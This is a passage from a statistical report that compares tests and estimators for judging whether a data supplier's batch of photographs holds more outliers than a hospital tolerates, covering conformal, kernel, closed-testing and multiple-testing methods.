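The Storey-type test compares the count with what a supplier at the threshold would send if the score caught all of its outliers. In that case, the share of normal-looking photographs would be (1 − π_th)(1 − λ). As the batch grows, the observed share settles at its expected value. The test therefore gains power with more data only if

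(1 − π)(1 − λ) + π(1 − d) < (1 − π_th)(1 − λ),

which simplifies to

π(d − λ) > π_th(1 − λ).

This condition follows from the definition of the count and from the step in the proof by Vejling and colleagues that sets the outliers' contribution to zero, but it is not a published theorem. It assumes a calibration sample large enough to estimate the cut-off precisely.

With λ = 0.1, π_th = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the left side is 0.4π and the right side is 0.09, so π must exceed 0.225. A supplier at π = 0.2 sends normal-looking photographs at a rate of 0.82, slightly above 0.81, the rate the test uses for an acceptable supplier. Its chance of rejection is 2 percent with 40 photographs and falls toward zero as the batch grows. With d = 0.8, π must exceed only about 0.13. If d is 0.19 or less, the test has no lasting power even against a supplier that sends only outliers.

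The same condition follows from the Storey estimator. In a very large batch, the estimate approaches π(d − λ)/(1 − λ) instead of π, and the test gains power when this value exceeds the threshold. For π = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the value is 0.133, only just above the threshold of 0.1, so the hospital would need 1,100 photographs to detect a supplier with three times the tolerated contamination.

The hit rate depends on the cut-off as well as the score. A low cut-off catches nearly all outliers if they differ plainly from inliers, and a higher one only adds false positives. When the difference is slight, a low cut-off misses too many outliers.

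Vejling and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with two-dimensional data. Inliers followed a standard normal distribution, and outliers followed the same distribution with a shifted centre. The score was the negative distance from the inliers' centre. With a threshold of 0.5 and a true contamination factor of 0.7, a very small λ worked best when the shift was four standard deviations in each dimension, and a moderate λ worked best when it was two. The Fisher version was fairly powerful for the larger shift but had very little power for the smaller one, because few outliers had the tiny p-values that it emphasises.

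### Simulations with a single supplier

Vejling and colleagues used the same artificial data to vary one quantity at a time, with the larger shift, a threshold of 0.1 and a 5 percent significance level. With 100 calibration points, power rose quickly to 1 as the contamination factor increased, and larger batches generally had higher power. The Storey version had the highest power.

They then fixed the batch size at 100 points and the contamination factor at 0.3, and varied the size of the calibration sample. The Storey and Quantile versions came close to full power with as few as 20 calibration points. This is encouraging for a small hospital, but the conditions were favourable because the outliers were far away and the receiver did not have to use any data to learn a score.

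A larger batch helps here because the hospital tests only one hypothesis about each supplier, and every photograph adds evidence about it. If the hospital instead searches for individual outliers, each extra photograph adds another hypothesis, and the method can lose power unless the calibration sample grows too.

For real images, Vejling and colleagues used the hospital's sample sizes again. They set the contamination factor to 0.3 and simulated the test 2,000 times for thresholds of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. They used a class-wise classifier score and summarised the results by the area under the cumulative curve of the contamination p-values, which equals 1 minus the average p-value. The area is 0.5 if the p-values are uniform and close to 1 if the test nearly always finds strong evidence.

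On retinal images, the area for the Storey version fell from 0.95 to 0.82 and then to 0.59 as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.2. The supplier's contamination stayed the same, so its distance to the threshold shrank from 0.3 to 0.1. An area of 0.59 means an average p-value of 0.41, which is very weak evidence.

On handwritten letters, where upper and lower case were the two kinds of data, the areas were 0.79, 0.52 and 0.26. The last is well below 0.5, so the test treated a supplier above the threshold as if it were safely below it. The hit-rate condition explains this. With the cut-off of 5/41, a supplier with π = 0.3 stands out from a threshold of 0.1 only if the score catches more than 41 percent of outliers, and from a threshold of 0.2 only if it catches more than 71 percent. The areas suggest a hit rate of around 40 percent for letters and just over 70 percent for retinal images.

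The Quantile version lost less power as the threshold rose. On letters its area was 0.72 at a threshold of 0 and still 0.52 at 0.2. The parameter settings probably explain much of the difference. With i₀ = 13, the Quantile version uses the 14th largest of 40 p-values, which is around one half in a batch like this. Its result therefore depends on how many photographs score better than a typical inlier, and few outliers do. The Storey version, with its cut-off of 0.12, counts every outlier that scores above the bottom eighth of the calibration scores. A Storey-type test with a higher cut-off would share some of the Quantile version's advantage, but it would have lower power where the score is good.

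The missed outliers also made the test more cautious than its nominal level. For suppliers exactly at a threshold of 0.2, an exact test would give an area of 0.5. The Storey version gave 0.35 on retinal images and 0.17 on letters, while the Quantile version gave 0.49 and 0.44. Suppliers exactly at a threshold of zero have no outliers to miss, and for them the Storey version gave close to 0.5 on both datasets.

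### Which outliers a score can catch

Vejling and colleagues compared 14 scores on nine kinds of contamination. They measured the area under the cumulative curve of the outliers' conformal p-values, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The table shows some of the results. "Wrong labels" are handwritten digits with incorrect labels, "noisy digits" are handwritten digits with random noise added, and "blurred photographs" are out-of-focus pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of everyday things.

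| Score | Retinal images | Wrong labels | Noisy digits | Blurred photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Autoencoder, class-wise | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression classifier | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression classifier, class-wise | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Residual network classifier | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
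| Residual network classifier, class-wise | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Every score that ignored the class failed on wrong labels, while all the class-wise scores reached about 0.80 or more. On blurred photographs, 12 of the 14 scores were between 0.35 and 0.53. Only the two classifiers based on a residual network, a neural network often used for images, detected the blur.

An area far below 0.5 is worse than guessing. The autoencoder was excellent on retinal images, but on noisy digits it usually ranked the outliers as more normal than the inliers. A batch of such digits would produce more normal-looking points than a clean batch, so the test would become less likely to reject the supplier as contamination increased. The receiver would not notice, because the error guarantee would still hold.

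Class-wise scores are sometimes the less safe choice. A one-class support vector machine scored 0.82 on retinal images when it used all 60 fitting photographs together, but only 0.53 when it treated the five grades separately. The classifier scores dropped less. The score a hospital should prefer therefore depends on whether it is mainly worried about different cameras or careless grading, and most hospitals will not know which problem to expect.

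Vejling and colleagues warn that the residual network, though it seems the obvious choice for images, is more complex and can overfit, in which case outlier detection may fail completely. They also used 60 of the 100 reference points for fitting because a good score often depends on having enough data for fitting, even though this leaves fewer points for calibration.

The receiver normally has no labelled outliers for comparing scores, and picking the score that gives the most striking result would invalidate the guarantee. Magnani and colleagues solve this for their own tests by setting aside another group of inliers for tuning. They mix the calibration points with the points under test and treat the mixture as a test batch. They then choose the score and test that find the most outliers in it, using the tuning group as a temporary calibration sample. The final test remains valid because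 this choice does not depend on which points in the mixture are the receiver's own.

In a simulation with 1,000-dimensional data, one-class scores generally did better than classifiers, but classifiers did better on several data sets with fewer dimensions. This supports using the data to choose the score. However, the method needs a large reference sample. The simulation used 1,000 inliers for training, 750 for calibration and 250 for tuning, whereas the hospital has 100 photographs for all three purposes.

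### Outliers that partly resemble the receiver's data

Some outliers can't be detected because the receiver's own distribution produces the same kind of point. A handwritten lowercase "c" often looks like a small capital "C", which may be one reason the scores performed poorly on letters.

Suppose that every retinal photograph is either sharp, soft or dark. The receiver's camera and an older camera produce these three kinds in different proportions. A supplier takes half of its photographs with each kind of camera, so its contamination factor is 0.5.

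| Kind | Receiver's P0 | Older camera | Supplier's mixture | Supplier divided by P0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Soft | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Dark | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

The receiver sees only the proportions in the second and fourth columns. Several explanations fit them, and no amount of data can tell these apart. In the true explanation, π = 0.5. Another is that 70 percent of the photographs come from P0 and the other 30 percent from a camera whose photographs are 30 percent soft and 70 percent dark, none of them sharp. This gives exactly the same mixture with π = 0.3. The supplier could even have a single camera with the proportions in the fourth column, in which case every photograph is an outlier and π = 1.

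The ambiguity arises because the older camera's distribution can be split into 40 percent P0 and 60 percent something else. Blanchard and colleagues call an outlier distribution a *proper novelty distribution* if it contains no share of P0. They proved that every mixture has exactly one decomposition into P0 and a proper novelty distribution, except when the mixture equals P0. The contamination factor in that decomposition is the smallest one consistent with the data, which is 0.3 in the example.

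The last column of the table gives a quick way to find this minimum. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) explains that the largest possible share of inliers equals the lowest ratio of the mixture's density to P0's density. Here that ratio is 0.70, for sharp photographs. If more than 70 percent of the supplier's photographs came from P0, more than 35 percent of them would have to be sharp. This maximum overstates the inlier share by the true contamination factor times the share of P0 hidden in the outliers, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

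Jain, White and colleagues (2016) proved in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that every inlier share from just above zero up to this maximum fits the mixture equally well. A method that searches for the most likely share should therefore find that the likelihood is flat up to the maximum and declines beyond it. Only the maximum can be identified from the data.

The Storey-type test has the same limit. Suppose the score ranks dark photographs lowest and sharp ones highest. With a cut-off of 0.2, only the dark photographs look odd, the hit rate is 0.5, and the large-sample estimate of the contamination factor is 0.5 × 0.3/0.8, or about 0.19. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the sharp photographs look normal, the hit rate rises to 0.8, and the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.3. No other score or cut-off can give a higher estimate. A receiver with a threshold of 0.4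 would therefore keep buying from this supplier indefinitely, even though half of the supplier's photographs are outliers.

This is an instance of a general inequality from Blanchard and colleagues. Take any rule that labels photographs as normal or odd. Then

π ≥ 1 − (share of the supplier's photographs labelled normal) / (share of P0 labelled normal).

The Storey estimator is the right-hand side for the rule "normal if the p-value exceeds λ", with the observed count in place of the true share. Each score and cut-off therefore gives its own lower limit on the contamination factor, and the limit from the best possible rule is the smallest factor that can explain the data. But that rule may call very few photographs normal, and a ratio of two small shares is hard to estimate. A receiver with limited data has to accept a lower limit that is somewhat smaller but more reliable.

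These lower limits remain valid when the outlier distribution partly contains P0, so hidden inliers reduce the test's power but do not cause false rejections. Blanchard and colleagues also built an estimator that converges to the smallest explanatory factor as both samples grow. But they proved that if the data can take infinitely many values, no estimator can guarantee a rate of convergence for all distributions. At any fixed sample size, every estimator has a sizeable average error on some distributions.

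In the three-kind example, the number of possible values is finite, and the receiver could also obtain an upper limit on the smallest explanatory factor. With enough photographs, the receiver could show that this factor lies between, say, 0.28 and 0.32, but still could not rule out a true contamination factor of 0.5 or 1.

Vejling and colleagues assume that outliers follow a proper novelty distribution. This holds if some photographs from P0 could never have come from the outlier source, which is plausible for two very different cameras but not guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues describe real problems where the equivalent assumption fails. In gamma-ray detection, for instance, background radiation usually covers a wider range of energies than the radioactive source of interest, so every energy the source emits also occurs in the background.

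Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. Zhu and colleagues proved that the inlier share can be calculated from the highest probability that a point in some region of the data is an inlier and the lowest density ratio in that region. Suppose the hospital checked the camera serial numbers for the supplier's sharp photographs and found that five in seven came from its own kind of camera. Multiplying 5/7 by the ratio 0.70 gives the correct inlier share, 0.5. If the hospital knew only an upper limit on the probability that a sharp photograph is an inlier, the same method would give an estimate at least as good as before.

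The ambiguity may not matter for training a model, because all of the explanations give the same distribution of photographs and a model trained on them would be equally good whichever was true. It does matter if the contract specifies a particular camera, or if the older camera's photographs differ in a way the data do not record.

### The smallest detectable contamination

A receiver that tolerates no outliers needs to know how small a contaminated fraction it can detect in a batch of n points. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) begins with the easiest case, in which the receiver knows the distributions of inliers and outliers exactly.

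When the two distributions overlap everywhere, the detectable fraction is of order 1/√n. For a 5 percent error level and 80 percent power, their formula gives about

2.49 / √(nσ²),

where σ² is the average over P0 of (f₁/f₀ − 1)², and f₁/f₀ is the ratio of the outlier density to the inlier density. The more the distributions differ, the larger σ² becomes. Applied to the three kinds of photograph, with the older camera as the known source of outliers, σ² is 0.63. A batch of 4,000 photographs would then reveal a contamination factor of about 0.05, and it would take 400,000 to reveal 0.005.

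Detection is much easier if outliers fall in a region where inliers never do. Suppose the other camera gives every photograph a green tint that the receiver's camera never produces. A single tinted photograph then proves contamination. If the contaminated fraction is 3/n, or 0.00075 for 4,000 photographs, a batch of n photographs contains at least one tinted photograph with probability of about 95 percent. The detectable fraction is therefore of order 1/n, which means the number of outliers the receiver needs does not grow with the batch. Between the two extremes, when inliers rarely fall in the region or outliers fall there only sometimes, Gaucher and colleagues found intermediate rates.

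They then replaced the known distributions with labelled samples of inliers and outliers. This suits their application, flow cytometry, in which a machine measures cells one by one and specialists have already marked examples of the rare cells they are looking for. In simulations with two clusters, the detectable fraction shrank as n^−0.97 when the clusters were far apart, as n^−0.76 at a medium distance and as n^−0.65 when they were close. With a standard kernel test, which compares two samples without examples of outliers, it shrank only as about n^−0.5.

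On real samples of 10,000 blood cells, a refined version of their test detected three cell types almost every time at their usual frequencies of 11 to 24 percent. It detected a fourth type, about 1 percent of cells, more than three-quarters of the time. The kernel test had little power at these frequencies. It did better in the simulations when the clusters were close and the samples small, because a few labelled outliers then give little information about where the rest will fall.

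The hospital can't rely on the faster rates, since it has no labelled outliers and does not know where to look for them. It also can't be sure that a region contains no inliers. If none of its 40 calibration photographs has a green tint, up to 7 percent of P0 could still be tinted, at 95 percent confidence. To detect a fraction of order 1/n, it would need a reference sample at least about as large as the supplier's batch.

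The 1/n rate also no longer holds once the receiver tolerates some outliers. With a threshold of 0.1, one tinted photograph doesn't prove that a supplier is unacceptable, because an acceptable supplier may send several. The hospital has to count them and judge whether there are too many. Even if it sorts the photographs perfectly, the smallest excess over the threshold that it can detect shrinks only as 1/√n.

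## What other tests allow for a tolerated fraction of outliers?

Most two-sample tests tolerate no outliers. A few methods besides the conformal contamination test allow some, but they usually limit the number of outliers in the batch rather than the supplier's contamination factor π. Other methods estimate π without testing it.

### Ordinary two-sample tests

For the hospital, the null hypothesis of an ordinary two-sample test is π = 0.

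The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the outlier scores of the two samples. For each score, the hospital calculates the share of its calibration photographs and the share of the supplier's photographs that score that low or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With n photographs in each sample, the hospital rejects at the 5 percent level if the gap exceeds about 1.92/√n, which is 0.30 for 40 photographs and 0.035 for 3,000.

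Like any zero-tolerance test, this test becomes stricter with more data. If a supplier has a contamination factor of 0.05 and its outliers all score below the inliers, the true gap is 0.05. The test will almost never detect this gap from 40 photographs, but from 3,000 it will almost always reject the supplier, even if the hospital tolerates 10 percent contamination.

A *permutation test* can use any statistic. The hospital pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the statistic for each split. It rejects the supplier if the real split gives a higher value than about 95 percent of the random ones. If π = 0, the real split is exchangeable with the random ones, so the error guarantee holds for samples of any size.

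Vejling and colleagues compared their four conformal tests with ordinary tests, setting the tolerated fraction of outliers to zero. They used two-dimensional normal data with distant outliers, 200 calibration points and 100 points from the supplier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the Sum version of the conformal test had the least power. The other three conformal versions had about the same power as the remaining permutation tests. A receiver that tolerates no outliers therefore seems to lose little power by using a conformal test. However, the comparison covered only one, easy kind of contamination and did not include a kernel test.

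The Sum version is closely related to the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a rank test from the 1940s. Magnani and colleagues show that averaging conformal p-values is equivalent to this test.

### Measuring distance with a kernel

A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are. The widely used Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, turns such a function into a distance between two distributions P and Q:

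MMD(P, Q) = √(E k(Y, Y′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(Y, Z)).

Here Y and Y′ are independent draws from P, Z and Z′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the expected value. The MMD is large if points resemble others from their own distribution much more than they resemble points from the other. With the Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

The ordinary kernel test estimates the MMD from the two samples and usually sets its rejection threshold by permutation, which is slow for large batches. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a variant that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Both versions test only whether π = 0.

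*On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2025) discusses the same problem for tests of whether data follow a given model. No model is exactly right, so a large enough sample always leads to rejection. Liu and Briol propose testing whether the data come from a mild perturbation of the model instead. The hospital, however, has only a sample from P0 and no model of it.

### A kernel test with an allowance for corruption

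One way to tolerate outliers is to raise the limit by the most that they could add to the test. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, do this in a test they call dcMMD. The receiver chooses r, the largest number of corrupted points it will tolerate in the two samples together. Let n be the size of the smaller sample and ε = r/n. The receiver rejects the supplier if

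estimated MMD > q + 2ε√(2K),

where q is the usual permutation limit and K is the largest value the kernel can take, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

The allowance comes from a bound on the influence of a single point. Replacing one point changes the estimated MMD by at most √(2K)/n, so replacing r points changes it by at most ε√(2K). In the worst case, corruption raises the real statistic and lowers the permutation limit, each by this amount. The factor of 2 in the allowance covers both effects. If the hospital tolerates four corrupted photographs in a batch of 40, ε is 0.1 and the allowance is 0.28 with a Gaussian kernel.

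This test's main advantage is that its error guarantee holds for samples of any size and for any corruption of up to r points. The guarantee holds even if an attacker looks at all the photographs before choosing which to replace, and changes some of the hospital's own. The conformal test lacks this protection because it assumes the inliers in a batch look like a random draw from P0. The kernel test also needs no fitted outlier score, so the hospital could use all 100 of its photographs for the comparison.

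The price is lower power. If a share π of the supplier's photographs come from an outlier distribution P_k, then

MMD(P0, supplier's mixture) = π × MMD(P0, P_k).

For a kernel with values between 0 and K, the two within-group averages in the MMD are at most K and the between-group average is at least 0. The MMD is therefore at most √(2K), and the supplier's mixture is at most π√(2K) away from P0. As the samples grow, q shrinks to zero, but the allowance stays at 2ε√(2K). The test can then reject the supplier reliably only if π√(2K) exceeds this allowance, so π must exceed 2ε.

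Even this limit assumes that the kernel treats all inliers as identical, all outliers as identical, and the two groups as having nothing in common. Suppose instead that the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.2 between the groups, with K = 1. The MMD between the groups is then √0.8, or 0.89, instead of the maximum of 1.41. With ε = 0.1, the test can reliably detect the supplier's contamination only if the contamination factor exceeds 0.32. The conformal test with a threshold of 0.1 can eventually detect any factor above 0.1 if its score catches every outlier.

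Schrab and Kim expect power to start rising as soon as the number of corrupted points exceeds r, if the corruption is as strong as possible. That would require an attack that both raises the real statistic and lowers the permutation limit by the full amount. In large samples of independent points, the permutation limit is already close to zero and can barely fall, so power starts rising only when the number of corrupted points exceeds about 2r.

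In one experiment, the researchers drew two samples of 2,000 points from the same 50-dimensional normal distribution and replaced some points in one sample with very distant ones. The ordinary kernel test rejected every time once the sample contained corrupted points. With r set to 200, 500 or 800, dcMMD kept its rejection rate below 5 percent up to r corrupted points. Its power then rose steeply, but in some experiments the rise began only well beyond r. For r = 800, the argument above implies that reliable rejection cannot begin before about 1,600 corrupted points. The test behaved similarly on film reviews when they replaced some reviews with random word counts.

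They also proved that no test can do better than this by more than a constant factor against arbitrary corruption. The smallest MMD that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√n or r/n, whichever is larger. They suggest that a less cautious test may be possible for milder corruption, such as the mixture model that describes the hospital's suppliers.

A supplier could also try to hide a difference by changing up to r of its photographs in any way it likes. The proof then guarantees detection in large samples only when the original MMD exceeds 4ε√(2K). For a mixture, π must therefore exceed 4ε even in the best case.

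The hospital must choose r carefully because its threshold applies to the supplier, while r applies to a single batch. With r = 4, a supplier at π = 0.1 would exceed the allowance in a batch of 40 with probability 0.37. Setting r = 7 reduces this probability to 0.04, which the hospital must add to the test's own error rate. But r = 7 also raises ε to 0.175, so contamination would have to exceed 35 percent to be detectable even in the best case. In larger batches the share of outliers stays closer to π, so the hospital can choose an ε only slightly above 0.1.

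### Counting the outliers in a batch

ACODE, a method by Magnani and colleagues (last revised in May 2026), gives a lower confidence bound on the number of outliers in a batch. It uses *closed testing*, a principle from 1976. For every possible subset of the batch, the hospital tests the null hypothesis that the subset contains only inliers. The size of the largest subset for which it cannot reject this hypothesis is the most inliers there could be. The number of photographs outside that subset is the lower bound on the number of outliers.

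The hospital does not need to correct for the huge number of subsets, because the guarantee depends only on the subset made up of all the true inliers. The hospital rejects that subset with probability at most 5 percent. If it does not reject it, the largest subset it fails to reject must be at least as big, so the lower bound on the number of outliers cannot exceed the true number. The bound is therefore correct with at least 95 percent confidence.

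In the earlier batch of 40 photographs, 27 look normal and 13 look odd at a cut-off of 0.1. We again assume that the calibration sample is very large, so each inlier has a 10 percent chance of looking odd. The hospital can test a subset by counting its odd-looking photographs.

The hospital tests whether 34 of the photographs could be inliers. The most plausible subset of that size contains all 27 normal-looking photographs and seven odd-looking ones. Seven or more of 34 inliers would look odd with probability 0.048, so the hospital rejects this subset at the 5 percent level. It also rejects larger subsets, which must contain even more odd-looking photographs. A subset of 33 can contain as few as six odd-looking photographs. Six or more would look odd with probability 0.11, so the hospital cannot reject that subset. It concludes that at most 33 photographs are inliers and at least seven are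 outliers.

A batch of 40 has about a trillion subsets, but the hospital needs to test only one of each size, the one with the highest p-values. If the hospital rejects that subset, it would also reject every other subset of the same size.

Seven outliers are 17.5 percent of the batch, so the hospital can be 95 percent confident that more than a tenth of the photographs in this batch are outliers. It can't conclude that the supplier's contamination factor exceeds 0.1, because a supplier exactly at that threshold sends seven or more outliers with probability 0.10. The bound accounts for uncertainty about which photographs are outliers, but not for chance variation in how many the supplier sends.

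The hospital can add the second source of error separately. It could use a 97 percent bound and reject the supplier when that bound is nine or more. The bound is too high with probability at most 0.03, and a supplier at the threshold sends nine or more outliers with probability 0.016, so the total error probability is below 5 percent. This rule requires 16 odd-looking photographs to reject the supplier, whereas the Storey-type test requires only 13. The Storey-type test is more powerful because it averages over the possible numbers of inliers instead of adding two worst-case error probabilities.

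The count is the better quantity if the hospital has already bought the batch and won't buy more. ACODE does not assume that the outliers arose at random, and each may come from a different source. The inliers must still be exchangeable with the calibration photographs, so the guarantee does not cover a supplier that selectively removes ordinary photographs.

The bounds also hold for all parts of the batch at once, so the hospital can look at the results, then pick out the photographs from one clinic and bound the number of outliers among them. In the example, at least seven of the 13 odd-looking photographs are outliers, but the lower bound for any one of them is zero, so the hospital doesn't know which to discard.

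Magnani and colleagues tested ACODE on simulated particle collisions from the 2020 LHC Olympics, a contest for physicists. Between 0 and 15 percent of the 10,000 collisions in each batch were outliers. The method used 10,000 ordinary collisions for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for choosing among six classifiers and five tests. The target confidence level was 90 percent.

ACODE's bounds were close to those from the best combination of classifier and test, which a user could identify only in hindsight. Trying every combination and keeping the most striking result gave too many false alarms. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney and Fisher tests were especially useful because both can accumulate weak evidence from many collisions. These batches were 250 times as large as the hospital's batch of 40 photographs, so the results are only weak evidence of how informative the bounds would be for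 the hospital.

Another experiment used outliers designed to escape notice. A simulated adversary trained a one-class support vector machine on ordinary data. For each outlier, it generated three ordinary points and kept the one closest to the machine's decision boundary. Each of these outliers looks ordinary on its own, but together their scores vary too little. The five standard tests failed to detect them, but a sixth test, which estimates the distribution of the outliers' scores from the data, succeeded.

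*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* gives an upper bound on the number of inliers with p-values below any cut-off. Subtracting this bound from the total number of photographs below the cut-off gives a lower bound on the number of outliers there. Because the bounds hold for all cut-offs at once, the hospital may choose the cut-off after seeing the p-values, which the Storey-type test does not allow.

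### Estimating the contamination factor

A p-value does not measure how contaminated a supplier is, because it also depends on the number of photographs. The batch with 27 normal-looking photographs gave a p-value of 0.030 and an estimated π of 0.25. A supplier with a true π of 0.15 would look much less contaminated, but with 4,000 photographs its p-value would be far below 0.001. An estimate of π helps the hospital tell a slight excess from a serious one. When money is limited, Vejling and colleagues would buy first from the suppliers with the lowest estimates.

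*Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) includes an estimator related to Storey's:

estimate of π = 1 − (average typicality of the supplier's data) / (average typicality of inliers).

Typicality here is a fitted model's density at a data point, raised to a chosen power. The Storey estimator has the same form if photographs above the cut-off have typicality 1 and the rest have 0.

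Suppose inliers have an average typicality of 0.5 and a quarter of the supplier's photographs are outliers. If the outliers' typicality is close to zero, the supplier's average is 0.375 and the method correctly estimates the outlier fraction as 0.25. If the outliers average 0.1, the supplier's average is 0.4 and the estimate falls to 0.20. The method therefore works best when outliers lie where inliers are rare under the model. It also gives a range of plausible values for π, but that range depends on a suitable model of the inliers, which is hard to specify for photographs.

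Any point estimate of the true factor also depends on an extra assumption, usually that the outlier distribution contains no share of P0. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) explains that this assumption cannot be tested directly from the observed data because it concerns the unseen outlier distribution.

We can instead use an independence assumption, which we can at least partly test on the data. For example, the brightness of a photograph and the patient's age might be unrelated within each hospital but related in a mixture of photographs from two hospitals. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) uses this idea to write the unknown share as a solution of a quadratic equation. Its estimate converges to the true share as the samples grow, if the independence assumption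 holds.

To use an estimate of the outlier fraction as a test, the hospital needs to know how far the estimate can exceed the true fraction by chance. If it rejects every supplier whose Storey estimate exceeds 0.1, then with 40 photographs and a score that catches all outliers, a supplier whose true fraction is exactly 0.1 would fail half the time. Researchers often report other measures of error. Jain and colleagues, for instance, judged their estimator by its average absolute error on simulated data and twelve real data sets. Even a small average error does not limit the probability of wrongly rejecting a particular supplier.

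Vejling and colleagues also note that the estimator from Ramaswamy and colleagues (2016) has no distributional guarantees, and that the Bayesian estimator from Perini and colleagues (2023) requires a prior and assumptions about the distributions.

### When the receiver has examples of the outliers

A hospital that already has photographs from the unwanted camera can use them to look for the same kind of contamination. The test by Gaucher and colleagues does this with a guarantee for samples of any size, but its null hypothesis is still π = 0. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) gives a lower confidence bound on π, which the hospital can compare with any threshold. The hospital first fixes a function that scores each photograph between 0 and 1, preferably high for outliers and low for inliers. It then averages the scores over the supplier's photographs (A), the clean examples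 (C) and the outlier examples (O). The basic estimate of π is (A − C)/(O − C). To allow for chance, the method lowers the numerator and raises the denominator by margins that are wide in small samples. With 40 photographs in each group, 95 percent confidence and a function that separates outliers from inliers perfectly, more than 64 percent of the supplier's photographs must be outliers before the bound exceeds 0.1. With 4,000 in each group, about 15 percent is enough. Both methods assume that the supplier's outliers come from the same distribution as the outlier examples, so their guarantees do not cover a new kind of contamination.

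### The methods side by side

In the table, "large samples only" means that the error guarantee is an approximation that improves as the samples grow.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions | Valid for finite samples? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, standard formula | π = 0 | Independent data points | Large samples only | Reject or keep |
| Permutation tests, including the ordinary kernel test | π = 0 | The two samples are exchangeable if π = 0 | Yes | p-value |
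| dcMMD | Both samples share a distribution, apart from at most r corrupted points | r chosen in advance; bounded kernel | Yes | Reject or keep |
| ACODE | The batch, or a chosen part of it, contains no outliers | Inliers exchangeable with the calibration sample | Yes with some of its tests, large samples only with others | Lower bound on the number of outliers; p-value |
| Conformal contamination test, Storey and Quantile versions | π ≤ π_th | Random mixing; inliers exchangeable with the calibration sample | Yes | p-value for each supplier |
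| Conformal contamination test, Fisher and Sum versions | π ≤ π_th | Same as for Storey and Quantile | Large samples only | p-value for each supplier |
| Supervised test | π = 0 | Examples from the same source as the supplier's outliers | Yes | Reject or keep |
| Supervised lower bound | π ≤ any chosen threshold | Same as for the supervised test; function fixed independently of the samples | Yes | Lower bound on π |
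| Point estimators of π | None | Usually that outliers contain no share of P0, or a substitute such as independence | No error guarantee for rejecting suppliers | Estimate of π |

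## How are many suppliers tested at once, and does excluding the flagged ones help?

A hospital that tests many suppliers is likely to make some errors, even if an error on any one supplier is rare. Suppose 100 suppliers all have contamination factors exactly at the tolerated threshold, and the score catches every outlier. A test at the 5 percent level wrongly rejects each supplier with a probability of up to 0.05, or up to about five suppliers on average.

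The hospital ranks every supplier's photographs against the same calibration sample, so wrongful rejections tend to come in clusters. This makes the number of wrongful rejections vary more but doesn't change its average. With 40 calibration photographs, the hospital rejects about three of the 100 borderline suppliers on average, but 12 or 13 if it has the unlucky calibration sample described earlier.

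The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of suppliers. With 100 suppliers, each fails only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less, and the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one supplier is at most 5 percent. But the correction greatly reduces power. With a very large calibration sample, the hospital could reject a supplier only if 22 or fewer of its 40 photographs looked normal, rather than 27 or fewer. The test's power against a supplier at π = 0.3 would fall from 0.77 to 0.19.

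### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A hospital with many suppliers to choose from can usually tolerate losing a few good ones, as long as most of those it rejects are bad. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of rejected suppliers that the hospital should have kept. The share counts as zero if the hospital rejects none.

The standard way to limit the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. The hospital picks a target rate q and sorts its K suppliers by p-value, lowest first. It compares the j-th p-value with the limit q × j/K and finds the last supplier whose p-value is within its limit. It then rejects that supplier and every supplier ranked before it.

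Here is an example with five suppliers, 40 calibration photographs and q = 0.10.

| Supplier | Normal-looking photographs out of 40 | Contamination p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| B | 27 | 0.057 | 0.04 |
| C | 27 | 0.057 | 0.06 |
| D | 31 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| E | 33 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Supplier C is the last whose p-value is within its limit, so the hospital rejects A, B and C, even though the p-values for A and B exceed their limits. With a Bonferroni correction at the same level, it would reject none of them, because every p-value is above 0.02.

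The limits come from an estimate of the share of rejections that are wrongful. If the hospital rejects every supplier with a p-value of x or less, it should expect at most Kx wrongful rejections. For x = 0.057, that is 0.285 suppliers, or 9.5 percent of the three it rejects. The procedure rejects as many suppliers as it can while keeping this share at or below q.

If K₀ of the K suppliers are acceptable, the FDR is at most q × K₀/K, provided the p-values are independent or meet a condition described below. When all the suppliers are acceptable, any rejection is a mistake, so the FDR is the probability of rejecting any supplier. For example, if the hospital tests 100 borderline but acceptable suppliers with q = 0.05, it has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting one or more of them.

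### Why the shared calibration sample matters

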